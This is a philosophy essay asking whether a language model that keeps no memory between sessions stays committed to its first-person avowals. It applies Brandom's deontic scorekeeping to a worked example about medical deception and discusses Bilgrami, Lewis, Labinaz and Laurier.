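# Holding a language model to what it said when it does not remember saying it: Brandom's deontic scorekeeping without the speaker's memory

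## A speaker that does not remember what it said

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known chatbots that run on such models. People use them to write, program and look things up, and also ask them for opinions. The models often answer in the first person, using phrases such as "I believe" or "I would never".

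When a person talks this way, other people can hold her to it. They can quote her words back to her a week later, ask for her reasons, and complain if she has since said the opposite. By default, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so it can declare a belief on Monday and have no record of it on Tuesday. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can hold a model to what it said once the conversation has ended. The answer depends partly on engineering, which is the easier part, and partly on what it is to be committed to a claim.

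### How a language model answers

The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers during training, which Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, divides into two phases. In the first, the program picks up patterns from terabytes of text, such as books, newspapers and a good part of the web. The second turns a program that can complete sentences into one that gives useful replies. After that the numbers stay the same, sometimes for months or years, and nothing a user types changes them. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who explains that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging file. A company may use logged conversations to train a later model, but that produces a different file.

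To answer, the program takes an input text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word long. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the same file can give different answers to the same question.

Nothing in this procedure carries over from one reply to the next. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because the software around the model keeps the transcript and sends it again with each new message. *Stateless*, Pocock's glossary entry for programmers, puts it this way: "The model isn't remembering the conversation; it's re-reading it." Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, also describes the interface as "stateless" and tells developers always to send the full history. In the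 guide's example, the first request contains only a greeting and comes to 12 input tokens. The next comes to 30 because it contains the greeting again, the model's reply, and the user's new question.

A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so part of a long conversation has to be left out. Google's *Manage application history* leaves it to the developer's application to select which part of the history to send. Anthropic also lets developers insert "synthetic" replies, written by someone else, in place of the model's own earlier replies. So even within a single conversation, the model's only access to what it said a minute ago is whatever text somebody supplies under its name. Anthropic is testing a service that keeps the conversation on its own servers, so that developers need to send only the new messages. This just changes where the transcript is stored, and a thread expires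 five minutes after the last request.

A session is one conversation, in which each new message is sent to the model together with the earlier turns. A stateless model is a language model that carries nothing from one session to the next unless someone puts text from earlier sessions back into its input.

### Memory as stored text

By 2026 the big consumer chatbots do put such text back into the model's input. OpenAI's 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how this developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024 the chatbot could save short notes, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called "dreaming", that compiles notes from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also keeps the notes up to date, so a trip planned for July is recorded as a past trip once July is over. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory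 to build on previous context* describes a similar system in Claude, which saves topics during a conversation and can search a user's earlier chats on request. In both products the software stores text and later adds some of it to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

These memory systems still miss things. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so it still fails about one time in six. Users can also chat without memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a temporary chat that creates no memories and, if the user chooses, draws on none. Claude's incognito chats create no memories either, and on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans memory is off until an owner turns it on. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026)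 point out in *Empty Commitments* that developers rarely tell a model what persists, so it may have no way to tell which arrangement it is running under.

A more important limit is that the notes are about the user and are available only in that user's sessions. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers covers the user's role and projects, the people in her life, and how she likes to work. It does not include opinions Claude has expressed. A search of past chats might turn one up, but only among the same user's chats. However well the memory feature works, what a model told one person does not reach another person's session. So even in 2026, a model is in effect stateless between two strangers who talk to it. The hard case for holding a model to its word is when added memory is absent or fails, and that case is common.

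### What an avowal is

An avowal is a first-person statement of what one believes, values or intends, such as "I believe that p", where p is any claim. The definition covers only the words and the act of saying them, so a language model can produce avowals whether or not it has beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about what a person does when she makes an avowal. On one view, she reports something she has observed in herself. David Armstrong, for example, took introspection to be the brain scanning itself, so that "I believe it will rain" is rather like a reading from an instrument. Opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* calls agentialists, object that this makes the speaker a spectator of her own mind. If someone asks her whether she believes there will be a third world war (Gareth Evans's example), she thinks about governments and armies and makes up her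 mind, rather than inspecting herself. For Richard Moran, her "I believe" then expresses a commitment to the truth of the claim, which is hers to maintain or revoke. Matthew Boyle holds that a person who consciously believes something is already aware of believing it in seeing the world that way, so she needs no second, inward look. Akeel Bilgrami goes furthest and says that a belief simply is a commitment. Gertler, who defends the other side in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, says the dispute is about what justifies people's statements about their own attitudes. Her side appeals to evidence or reliable detection, while agentialists appeal to a right that comes with being a rational agent.

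### Ada, Ben and the auditor

On Monday, Ada talks to a model about medical ethics, and it tells her, "I believe doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis." On Tuesday, Ben opens a new session with the same model and describes a patient who is terrified of what her scan will show. He asks whether her doctor may mislead her about the diagnosis, and the model says that deceiving a frightened patient is sometimes right. Ada and Ben each have only their own transcript, so neither has any reason to suspect a problem. An auditor is a third party who examines a model's statements across many sessions, most of them other people's. She has both transcripts and can see that the two statements conflict.

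Technically, nothing has gone wrong. The weights were the same on both days, but Ben's question came with a sympathetic case attached, and the random draw of tokens may also have contributed. It would be odd to say that the model changed its mind overnight, because Monday's sentence was not in Tuesday's input for it to reconsider. If a human ethicist had said both things, the auditor would ask her which statement she stands by, and she might answer that she had thought again, or that she had used "never" a little loosely. The model can give no such answer on Tuesday unless somebody pastes Monday's words into the session. Even then, it reads them as a person would read the minutes of a meeting she cannot recall attending.

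The significance of the auditor's finding depends on what an avowal is. If the model's "I believe" was a report on some inner state, she has found that such reports are unreliable. If it was a commitment, she may be able to make the more serious complaint that the model went back on what it told Ada, but only if Monday's commitment was still in force on Tuesday.

### Why memory seems necessary

The best argument that the commitment was not in force comes from Bilgrami's *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010). Bilgrami, who was writing about people, distinguishes commitments from dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. If a person supposedly tends to do something but doesn't do it in suitable conditions, that is a reason to doubt she had the tendency. But she can break a commitment and still have it, and she must then try to do better. Bilgrami concludes that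 she must know her own commitments, because "I cannot try and live up to something I do not know I possess."

According to this argument, the model is committed on Tuesday to what it told Ada only if it knows on Tuesday that it is committed. It has only its weights and the text of Ben's session to go on. Ben does not mention Ada, and the training that set the weights ended before her session began. So on Tuesday the model has no commitment to what it told Ada, and the auditor has not caught it breaking one.

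Bilgrami asks only that a speaker know the commitment, which is less than remembering having voiced it. Many people know what they think about lying to patients without being able to recall any occasion on which they said so. A model's weights might lead it to give the answer it gave Ada nearly every time anyone asks, with no memory involved, but in Bilgrami's terms that regularity would show only a disposition, not knowledge of a commitment. The reply to Ben is evidence against even the disposition. The weights also contain no record that the model gave its word to Ada in particular, because they were fixed before the conversation.

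Bilgrami's second argument is about blame. The philosopher P. F. Strawson held that resentment makes sense only as a response to free action. Bilgrami adds that it makes sense only where the agent knows the state of mind she acted from. Strict liability is the legal rule that makes people answer for a harm whatever they knew or intended. Bilgrami sees that his view seems to rule out any moral counterpart to it, and he is willing to accept that. On that view, someone who resents the model on Ada's behalf is mistaken.

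In both arguments, a commitment is a state of the speaker's mind. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), instead treats it as a social status, which a speaker undertakes by asserting something and which other speakers attribute to her. He uses the term "scorekeeping" for the practice of tracking these commitments and who is entitled to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarizes this practice briefly.

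If commitments are like that, Ada and the auditor might be able to keep track of the model's commitments on its behalf. That is the thought behind the memory-free claim:

*A speaker can stay committed to what it said although it keeps no memory of saying it.*

"Committed" means bound to a claim or to a course of action, and so open to being held to it. The claim is that a lack of memory does not, on its own, cancel a commitment that the speaker has undertaken. It is worded with "can" because it does not imply that every sentence a chatbot produces is binding. It also leaves open whether the model believed what it told Ada and what the model will tell the next person who asks. If the claim is right, the auditor may put Monday's sentence to the model on Tuesday as something the model is still committed to, and ask it to defend the sentence or withdraw it. Anyone who follows Bilgrami will deny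 that she may do this. So will anyone who agrees with *Asymmetric Communication* that keeping score takes reciprocal participation, and who concludes that a speaker must keep score itself before others can hold it to anything.

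## How deontic scorekeeping works

In Brandom's account of conversation, set out in chapter 3 of *Making It Explicit*, each participant keeps a list, for every speaker, of the claims that bind the speaker and the claims she has a right to make. This list is the speaker's deontic score, where "deontic" means having to do with duties and permissions. Brandom explains what a speech act does by describing how it changes the lists and which moves are proper afterward (pp. 142, 183). He calls this activity the game of giving and asking for reasons.

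Brandom concedes that the game is an "artificial idealization", though he thinks people should be able to recognize it as a version of what they do (pp. 158–159). MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest kind of scorecard as a list of the claims to which a speaker is committed, with a star beside each one to which she is also entitled. Hardly anyone writes such lists down, but Ada could keep one on an index card for the language model she talked to on Monday.

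### Commitment and entitlement

A speaker can be entitled to a claim as well as committed to it. Being entitled means having a right to the commitment, for example because she can give good reasons for it. Either status can occur without the other. A man who announces that a horse will win because he dreamed it is committed to the claim but not entitled to it. A detective with good but inconclusive evidence against the gardener is entitled to the claim that the gardener did it, but she is not committed to it until she says so.

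Brandom takes commitment and entitlement as two separate starting points (pp. 159–166). *Making 'Reasons' Explicit*, a paper on his account of inference, calls them his two "primitive normative concepts". He does not define one by the other, as moral philosophers often do with permission and obligation when they say that a person may do whatever she has no duty not to do. Applied to claims, such a definition would entitle a speaker to say anything she was not already committed to denying. Someone who had never thought about the fish in Lake Geneva would then be entitled to say that there are four million of them. The definition also relies on the notion of denying a claim, which Brandom wants to explain later, in terms of incompatibility.

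Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to define three relations between claims (p. 188). Let C be the set of claims a scorekeeper takes a speaker to be committed to, and E the set she takes the speaker to be entitled to.

- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other: if p is in C, then r is not in E.
- An inference preserves commitment if everyone committed to the premises is also committed to the conclusion: if the premises are in C, so is the conclusion. Anyone committed to "Milan is east of Turin" is committed to "Turin is west of Milan".
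- An inference preserves entitlement if a right to the premises normally brings a right to the conclusion: if the premises are in E, so is the conclusion, unless something in C is incompatible with it. "This match is dry and well made" entitles a speaker to "It will light if struck" (p. 169), but not if she is also committed to there being no oxygen in the room.

People can be, and often are, committed to two incompatible claims, but they cannot have a right to both. They can be caught in a contradiction only because both commitments stand. If a new commitment deleted every earlier one that clashed with it, each contradiction would count as a change of mind.

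### Attributing, undertaking and acknowledging

To attribute a commitment to a speaker is to treat her as bound by it, for example by complaining when she goes against it. Brandom explains undertaking a commitment in terms of attributing one. A speaker undertakes a commitment when she does something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to her (p. 162), as a recruit once did by taking the queen's shilling. She acknowledges a commitment when she treats herself as bound by it. A speaker who asserts something normally both undertakes a commitment and openly acknowledges it.

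Speakers usually undertake more commitments than they acknowledge. Suppose a woman says that she spent all of March in Lisbon and that her cousin got married in Oslo on March 12. She is committed to having missed the wedding, even if she has never connected the two claims, and a listener may draw the inference for her and say, "So you weren't there." As MacFarlane points out, the score depends on the inferences the scorekeeper accepts, whether or not the speaker accepts them. Scorekeepers who disagree about what follows from what will therefore keep different scores for the same speaker.

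It is less clear what a person committed to a claim, such as "Milan is east of Turin", has to do. Someone who has promised to send a report by Friday has to send it, but Brandom deals with such commitments to act separately (pp. 233–243). Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, notes the difficulty with claims and leaves it open. The most plausible answer is that the speaker has to defend the claim if someone properly challenges it.

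### Assertion, default and challenge

In Brandom's game, an assertion licenses other people to repeat the claim and use it as a premise, and it makes the speaker responsible for showing, if challenged, that she had a right to make it (pp. 167–180). Brandom (2018) combines these two roles when he describes claiming as exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible.

The license to repeat a claim would be of little use without the original speaker's responsibility to justify it. Suppose Ada repeats the language model's claim about diagnoses to her brother, a surgeon, and he asks why he should accept it. She can give her own reasons, or she can refer him to the speaker she got it from, which Brandom calls deferral. If she defers, her right to the claim depends on how well that speaker answers him.

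As long as nobody objects, others treat a speaker as entitled to her claim by default (pp. 176–178), so she does not have to justify it in advance. Without some such rule the game could hardly begin, because she would have to justify each claim with another, and that one with a third. An appropriate challenge removes the default entitlement. One way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, which the challenger may then have to defend.

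The speaker can win back her entitlement by asserting something that supports the claim, deferring to somebody else who made it, or replying that she saw the thing herself and is a reliable observer (pp. 172–174). If she can do none of these, the claim no longer supports anything else, and nobody may repeat it on her authority (p. 179). But she is still committed to it until she withdraws it, and in Brandom's game speakers face sanctions for being committed to a claim without being entitled to it.

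None of these rules depends on how the speaker arrived at her claim. MacFarlane counts this against Brandom, who presents inferring as the key to his account. In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, adds that it is red and a Winesap. A scorekeeper who thinks that red Winesaps are ripe will restore Tom's entitlement to his claim, even if Tom never reasoned from the apple's color and variety to its ripeness and sees no connection between them. MacFarlane concludes that Brandom has given rules for keeping score, not for reasoning.

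This helps anyone who keeps score on a language model, because the justification a model gives for an answer may have played no part in producing that answer. Ada can still accept the justification if it is a good one, without knowing what went on inside the program. But the stars on her card show nothing about how the model reasons.

### Ada's card for Monday

Suppose that Ada had described a case to the model before it said anything about deception. Mrs. Lind is frightened about her scan. The scan shows cancer, and her doctor, Dr. Okafor, has the result. The model restated these facts and added that doctors should spare their patients distress. Ada has the facts of the case (f) and the remark about distress (s) on her card, both with stars.

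She also thinks that s is a good reason, though not a conclusive one, for a further claim:

r: Deceiving a frightened patient about her diagnosis is sometimes right.

So she credits the model with entitlement to r, although it has not asserted r and is not committed to it. Then the model tells her that it believes the following:

p: Doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis.

If Ada treats this as a plain assertion of p, she has to update her card. Brandom gives the procedure on pages 190–191, and Labinaz breaks it down into five steps.

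1. Ada adds p to the model's commitments.
2. She adds whatever follows from p together with the model's other commitments. Given the facts of the case, p implies a claim about this doctor and this patient, q: Dr. Okafor should not tell Mrs. Lind that her scan is clear. The model has not said this, but Ada adds it as a commitment.
3. She removes any entitlement that the new commitment excludes. Because p is incompatible with r, the model loses its entitlement to r.
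4. She adds the entitlements that follow from those the model already has. The remark about distress would normally support r again at this point, but p blocks it. The same remark still entitles the model to say that Dr. Okafor should break the news gently.
5. She assesses the model's entitlement to p itself, by looking for good reasons for p among the claims to which the model is already committed and entitled. Neither f nor s supports p. But Ada has no objection to p either, so the default applies and she gives it a star.

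The fifth step affects the earlier ones. Now that p has a star, q gets one too, because p and f together are a good reason for q. MacFarlane notes that the scorekeeper has to repeat the process in this way, and that the full version is fairly complex.

The first two columns of the table show Ada's card before and after the model's statement. The other two show what the card would contain if the model had then disavowed q or asserted r.

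| Claim | Before p | After p | If the model then disavows q | If the model instead asserts r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (the facts of the case) | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed, entitled |
| s (spare patients distress) | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed, entitled |
| p (never deceive) | neither | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed only |
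| q (Dr. Okafor and Mrs. Lind) | neither | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed only |
| r (deceiving is sometimes right) | entitled only | neither | neither | committed only |

The last column shows open contradiction. MacFarlane again uses Tom as the example. Tom is committed both to boysenberries being red and to their being blue, so the scorekeeper leaves both claims on his list and stars neither. Ada would likewise add r and keep p, because asserting r does not withdraw p. The model would be committed to both but entitled to neither, and it would also lose its entitlement to q, which rested on p.

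### Withdrawing a claim and withdrawing a consequence

A disavowal is a speech act that withdraws or rejects a commitment. Brandom treats it as one of the moves auxiliary to assertion, along with challenges, queries and deferrals (pp. 191–193), and says its effect is to "un-undertake" the commitment. According to MacFarlane, the scorekeeper deletes the claim, along with any commitments that were on the list only as its consequences. The scorekeeper then rechecks the entitlements, because the deleted claim may have been blocking some.

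If the model disavowed p, Ada would delete both p and q. The model would also regain its entitlement to r, since s still supports r and nothing left on the card blocks that entitlement.

The result is different if the model disavows only q. Suppose Ada says, "So Dr. Okafor mustn't tell her that the scan is clear," and the model answers, "No, I wouldn't go that far." The model is still committed to p and f, which together imply q. If Ada deleted q, she would have to put it back the next time she worked through the second step. The model never asserted q, so it had no statement to take back. The only change is that Ada now knows the model does not acknowledge q, so the third column of the table is the same as the second.

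To get rid of q, the model has to give up something that implies it. It could say that "never" was too strong, or that it had misunderstood whose scan it was. It could also dispute the inference and argue that if Mrs. Lind had asked in advance to hear only good news, Dr. Okafor would not be deceiving her. Ada would then have to decide whether she agrees, because her own view of what follows from p determines what she puts on the card.

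MacFarlane, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, points out that when a person finds that her claim implies something she cannot accept, it may be more sensible to drop the claim than to accept the implication. So the rules make the model answerable for q as long as p stands, without requiring it to start believing q.

### One score or many

Brandom adapted the idea of a score from the American philosopher David Lewis, whose *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares a conversation to a game of baseball. At any moment a baseball game has a score of seven numbers: the runs of each team, the half, the inning, and the strikes, balls and outs. Some rules determine how the score changes with what the players do, and others determine which play is correct given the score. Conversations work in much the same way, except that their score includes things like what the speakers take for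 granted. The score at one time and the course the conversation then takes together determine the later score, or at least narrow it down.

Brandom keeps this structure, treating the significance of an assertion as a mapping from the score before it to the score after it. Lewis gives each conversation a single score, which he identifies with whatever the participants' "mental scoreboards" register. Brandom instead has each participant keep a separate score for every participant, including herself (pp. 185–186), so two people keep four scores between them and three people keep nine.

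On Lewis's account, each conversation has its own score, so there would be nothing wrong with p being taken for granted in Ada's conversation and r in Ben's. On Brandom's account, a scorekeeper keeps a score for each speaker, so someone who had both transcripts could at least try to record p and r in the same speaker's score.

Brandom's account is also stricter than Lewis's. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules. According to Lewis, conversation is more flexible, because its score tends to adjust so that whatever people say counts as correct play. If someone says out of the blue that all Fred's children are asleep, and nobody objects, everyone now takes it for granted that Fred has children. Lewis calls this accommodation. Had the model asserted p and then r in the same conversation, a listener might have accommodated it by taking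 "never" a little more loosely. Under Brandom's default entitlement, a claim also stands if nobody objects, but a speaker who is committed to two incompatible claims has still broken the rules, like the batter.

*Scorekeeping* (2018) combines the two accounts in one model of the score. In this model, a speaker who asserts something both proposes adding it to what the participants take for granted and undertakes a commitment. What Ada and the language model took for granted on Monday could then lapse when their conversation ended, but that would leave open whether the commitment lapsed too.

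### Is "I believe" an assertion?

Ada put p on her card because she treated the model's avowal as a plain assertion. But the model's sentence began with "I believe", and Labinaz argues that Brandom's account cannot properly distinguish such statements from plain assertions. He compares "The red pen is on the wooden table in the kitchen" with versions that contain "probably", "might", "I suppose", "I guess", "I think" or "I am certain".

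The questions a listener may fairly ask depend on how the speaker puts the claim. A plain assertion invites "How do you know?", "probably" or "I think" invites "What makes you think so?", and "I am certain" invites "Why are you certain?" Listeners may also repeat a plain assertion as fact, but a "probably" does not entitle them to do so. In one real example, Sigmar Gabriel, then Germany's foreign minister, said that *perhaps* there was now a chance of a soft Brexit. A journalist could ask what made him think so, but had no right to ask anything more demanding.

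Labinaz argues that Brandom's scorekeeper has no way to record this, because a speaker either is or isn't committed to a claim, and either is or isn't entitled to it. One of Brandom's own arguments adds to the problem. "Rational beings never evolved" could be true if the pen is on the table, but not if anyone thinks it is. So "I think the pen is on the table" and "The pen is on the table" exclude different things, and the second does not follow from the first. The same is true even of "I am certain that the pen is on the table". Brandom says something similar about "The pen looks red": a person who says this is holding back from claiming that the pen *is* red.

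Labinaz considers a reply on Brandom's behalf. If a commitment to a claim is a duty to justify it, a weaker claim could carry a lighter duty. Someone who says that the pen might be on the table would have to show only that this is possible. Labinaz objects that the reply does not cover "I guess" and "I suppose", that it fits poorly with Brandom's idea of holding back, and that it is unclear what would follow from a "might" claim. The last objection seems too strong. If the pen might be on the wooden table in the kitchen, it follows that it might be in the kitchen, and a scorekeeper could record that. So the reply works fairly well for "might" and "probably", but less well for "I think" and "I believe", which are about the speaker as well as the pen.

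Labinaz's own proposal draws on J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who founded speech act theory. On this view, statements can vary in how good a right the speaker claims to have to make them, how far she commits herself, and how much she emphasizes that the belief is hers. "I am certain" emphasizes her belief and indirectly strengthens her commitment, while "I think" ties the claim to her own point of view and so weakens it. Labinaz grants that this may not affect Brandom's main project, which is to explain how sentences get their meaning. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep score on real conversations, as Ada does.

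A speaker who avows p is best understood as undertaking a commitment to p, even though p does not follow from the fact that she believes it. On the strictest reading, the model told Ada only about itself, and p should not be on her card at all. That is hard to accept, because they were discussing medical ethics, not the model's psychology, and "I believe" introduced its opinion on the subject. It would also have been absurd for the model to say, "I believe doctors should never deceive a patient, but sometimes they should." G. E. Moore drew attention to this kind of absurdity, which would be puzzling if the first half of the sentence committed the speaker to nothing about doctors. Moran's view of avowals gives the same result.

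However, an avowal gives listeners a weaker license than a plain assertion. Ada can hold the model to p, ask why it thinks so, and object if it later asserts r, but she cannot present p to her brother as established fact on the model's word. A star doesn't show this difference, so she should write "I believe" next to p on the card. If the model had said only that some ethicists think doctors should never deceive a patient, she should have left p off, because the model would have committed itself only to a claim about ethicists. Chatbots produce all these kinds of sentences, often in the same reply, and a scorekeeper who records them all as plain assertions will find contradictions where there are none.

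## The argument that a commitment can outlast memory

Ada's card for Monday lists p, the claim that doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis, with "I believe" written next to it. By Tuesday the model retains no trace of the conversation. If losing that trace ends the commitment, Ada should cross p off. Otherwise p stays on the card, and the auditor may rely on it when she compares what the model told Ada with what it told Ben.

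Nobody seems to have published an argument that a language model's commitment can outlast its memory of making it. The argument below is a reconstruction from passages of *Making It Explicit* in which Brandom was writing about people. The nearest published position is that of *Asymmetric Communication*, which grants that a program's output can lead people to keep score but denies that the program keeps score itself. It leaves open how long a commitment lasts.

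### Four premises

1. To undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute that commitment (p. 162).
2. Attributing a commitment is the basic attitude, and Brandom explains undertaking in terms of it (p. 166).
3. Anyone who overhears an assertion, or finds out about it in some other way, ought to attribute the commitment to the speaker (p. 186).
4. A commitment ends when the speaker discharges it, when someone with the right to do so releases her from it, or when she disavows it. Forgetting is none of these.

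So a commitment can survive the speaker's forgetting it.

Premises 1 and 2 make a commitment depend on how it is appropriate to treat the speaker, rather than on what is in her head. They don't require anyone to be treating her that way at the moment. If Ada lost her card and forgot the conversation, it would still be appropriate to attribute p to the model, though someone would then have to find that out. Whether a transcript creates the commitment or only proves it is a further question. Premise 3 introduces the auditor, who took no part in Monday's conversation but has read it. Ben has had no chance to find out about the conversation, so he makes no mistake in leaving p off his score for the model.

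Without premise 4, the auditor could say only that the model was committed on Monday. How a commitment ends depends on its kind. Someone who has promised to send a report discharges the promise by sending it, and the person waiting for the report can also release her. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of AI agents in workplace chats, argues that the power to release should depend on standing over the promise, not rank. But a speaker never finishes defending a claim such as p, because she can defend it successfully on Tuesday and face a new challenge on Wednesday. Ada can lose interest in p but can hardly release the model from it, so the remaining way to end the commitment is for the model to disavow p.

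Premise 4 also has support from outside Brandom's system. In *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, Ball starts from the fact that people can retract assertions. Retracting an assertion doesn't change the fact that the speaker made it, so Ball concludes that the retraction must undo a state that the assertion produced. This state is the commitment, which begins when the speaker makes the assertion and "then lasts indefinitely", until she retracts it. Ball disagrees with Brandom about most of what asserting involves, which makes their agreement on this point more useful.

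One premise of the argument is that the model undertook a commitment on Monday. Someone who thinks a language model cannot undertake commitments can reject that premise without discussing what happened overnight.

### The recruit who took the queen's shilling

Brandom's example of a man who commits himself without knowing it comes from eighteenth-century England (pp. 162–163). A man could enlist by accepting a coin, the queen's shilling, from a recruiting officer. This helped recruits who couldn't sign their names, but it also let recruiters offer the coin to drunk men in taverns as though it were a present. A man who took it would learn the next day that he had enlisted.

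By taking the coin, the man made it appropriate for the army to treat him as a soldier, and by premise 1 that was enough to enlist him. He didn't have to intend it or understand it. The case bears on memory because, from taking the coin until he woke up, he was enlisted and didn't know it, although the recruiting officer did. Bilgrami's view rules this out, because he holds that a person must know her commitments to try to live up to them. A defender of Brandom can agree that the sleeping recruit can't try to live up to his enlistment until somebody tells him about it, but deny that this means he hasn't enlisted.

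Still, the recruit is a poor model for what happened to Ada. For one thing, the recruiter tricked him. Many people would say that he was never really bound and that the army simply behaved as if he were. Courts today will often let a person out of a contract she signed when she was too drunk to understand it, at least if the other party could see the state she was in. If that is the right verdict on the recruit, the example shows how an institution can press a man into service and tells us little about commitment. Nobody tricked the model on Monday. Ada asked it about medical ethics and it answered. (People do sometimes coax statements out of chatbots with elaborate set-ups, and those cases are more like the tavern.)

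The army can also court-martial a recruit who doesn't turn up. This is an external sanction, a penalty that hurts him whatever he thinks about the coin, and it explains much of the feeling that he is a soldier whether he likes it or not. A speaker who asserts p and can't defend it faces no comparable penalty. Mostly, people just stop taking her word for it.

The most important difference for memory is that the recruit, after one night of ignorance, learns what he did and remembers it. The model starts every session from the same weights, so someone would have to tell it about Monday again each time. A closer parallel would be a recruit with amnesia whose sergeant has to tell him every morning that he enlisted. This man still seems to be a soldier when he wakes up, but it would be clearly unjust to court-martial him for missing a parade held before the sergeant came in that morning.

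Brandom contrasts the recruit's case with promising (p. 165). A person who makes a promise normally knows that she is making one, so she acknowledges the commitment in the act of undertaking it. In this respect the model's "I believe" resembles a promise more than it resembles taking the coin, since the sentence openly presents the speaker as holding the view. So the recruit's case makes it plausible that a person can have a commitment while knowing nothing about it, but it doesn't show that claims work the way enlistment did.

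### Must the speaker go on acknowledging it?

Premises 1 and 2 may give onlookers too much power. Later in the same chapter, Brandom says that self-attribution and attribution by others must work together to institute commitments, that is, to bring them into being (p. 197). So other people's attitudes apparently aren't enough. This is a problem for the example of the recruit, who attributed no commitment to himself when he took the coin. Either he wasn't committed in the full sense, or the remark on page 197 covers only commitments to claims.

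Brandom credits the idea to Hegel. In a passage that Houlgate (2013) quotes, Brandom says that a speaker decides which commitments to take on. He writes of these commitments, "Apart from my acknowledgement, they have no normative force over me." But he holds that other people's attitudes determine exactly what she has committed herself to, and that she has at least implicitly given them the authority to determine it.

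Whether that sentence defeats the argument depends on when a speaker has to acknowledge a commitment for it to have force. If she has to acknowledge it only at the start, p qualifies, because on Monday the model avowed p and Ada attributed it. If she has to keep acknowledging it, p has no force over the model in Ben's session, where the model doesn't acknowledge it, and may have lost its force when Monday's session ended.

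The first reading fits the rest of Brandom's account better. A rule of constant acknowledgement would eliminate every commitment that speakers have without noticing, such as the Lisbon traveler's commitment to having missed the wedding. Even if the rule applied only to claims the speaker made, and not to what follows from them, she could free herself from a claim by silently ceasing to acknowledge it. Brandom lets speakers withdraw claims, but they have to disavow them, and others can then update their scores. If a speaker could withdraw silently, it would be hard to see how she depends on others to hold her to the commitment, as she does in the passage in Houlgate.

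Someone defending the argument might state it cautiously, since Brandom was not thinking of speakers who lose every conversation they have. So it is worth asking whether the argument could still hold if the speaker had to keep acknowledging the claim to remain committed to it.

A commitment might outlast memory, because Brandom describes acknowledged commitments as those a speaker is disposed to avow (p. 194), and a disposition can last without any memory of a particular conversation. A woman who is fast asleep still acknowledges, in this sense, that Milan is east of Turin, even if she has no idea when she first said so. Suppose a model answers p on Monday when asked whether doctors may deceive their patients, and doesn't remember this on Tuesday. Its weights haven't changed, so if they made p a likely answer on Monday, they also make it a likely answer on Tuesday. If an auditor asked the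 same question in a thousand new sessions on Tuesday and got p 950 times, there would be a good case that the model still acknowledges p.

Such a disposition isn't a substitute for remembering, though, because the model had it before Ada arrived and would have had it if she had never asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on how to study deception in language models, illustrates the difference with a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a number in mind. After several turns of questions, the user asks which number it chose, and the model names one. This answer doesn't show that the model chose the number at the beginning, because the user's last question is new input that puts the model into a new state. Until then, the model was in the same state in every run of the game, including runs that ended with different numbers, so it can't have chosen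 a different number in each. It may still strongly favor one number.

"Commitment" in that paper means a choice hidden inside the model, not a social status, but the paper's warning still applies to Ada's case. If the auditor asked the model on Tuesday what it had told Ada and it answered p, this would not show that it had kept anything from Monday, because the same weights would have produced the same answer again. Brandom's account doesn't need the model to have kept anything, because the model said p to Ada openly, whereas in the guessing game it announced no number for anyone to hold it to.

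So a lasting disposition can partly replace memory by keeping the model ready to assert p and argue for it. But the model can't learn from that disposition that it gave its word to Ada, and this limit matters much more for promises than for opinions. If speakers did have to keep acknowledging their claims, a model would stay committed to the views it gives consistently, however people phrase the question. Its answer to Ben, r (that deceiving a frightened patient is sometimes right), suggests that p might not be one of those views.

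### What a commitment obliges a speaker to do

Even if p stays on the model's score, it may not follow that the model ought to do anything about it. In *Making 'Reasons' Explicit*, the philosopher Daniel Laurier doubts that commitment is a normative notion, meaning one that concerns what people ought to do or have reason to do. Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as the counterparts of obligation and permission. But an obligation to do something implies permission to do it, while a speaker can be committed to something without being entitled to it. Commitments don't seem to supply reasons either. A man who has said he will kill his neighbor is committed to killing him, but this gives him no reason to do it, at least not in the sense that good evidence gives someone a reason to believe a claim.

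Laurier's main argument is about inference. On Brandom's definitions, a speaker can't be committed to the sky's being red without also being committed to its not being blue. Laurier points out that this involves no "ought", because having one commitment without the other would be impossible rather than irrational. An "ought" applies only to what the speaker acknowledges. A speaker who accepts that the sky is red but refuses to accept that it isn't blue is being irrational. Laurier therefore treats acknowledgements as the source of normativity, and finds it hard to see what role remains for commitments.

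That would leave the argument about memory formally intact but pointless. The commitment to p would stay on the model's score on Tuesday, but only as a record, and the model would violate nothing by telling Ben the opposite.

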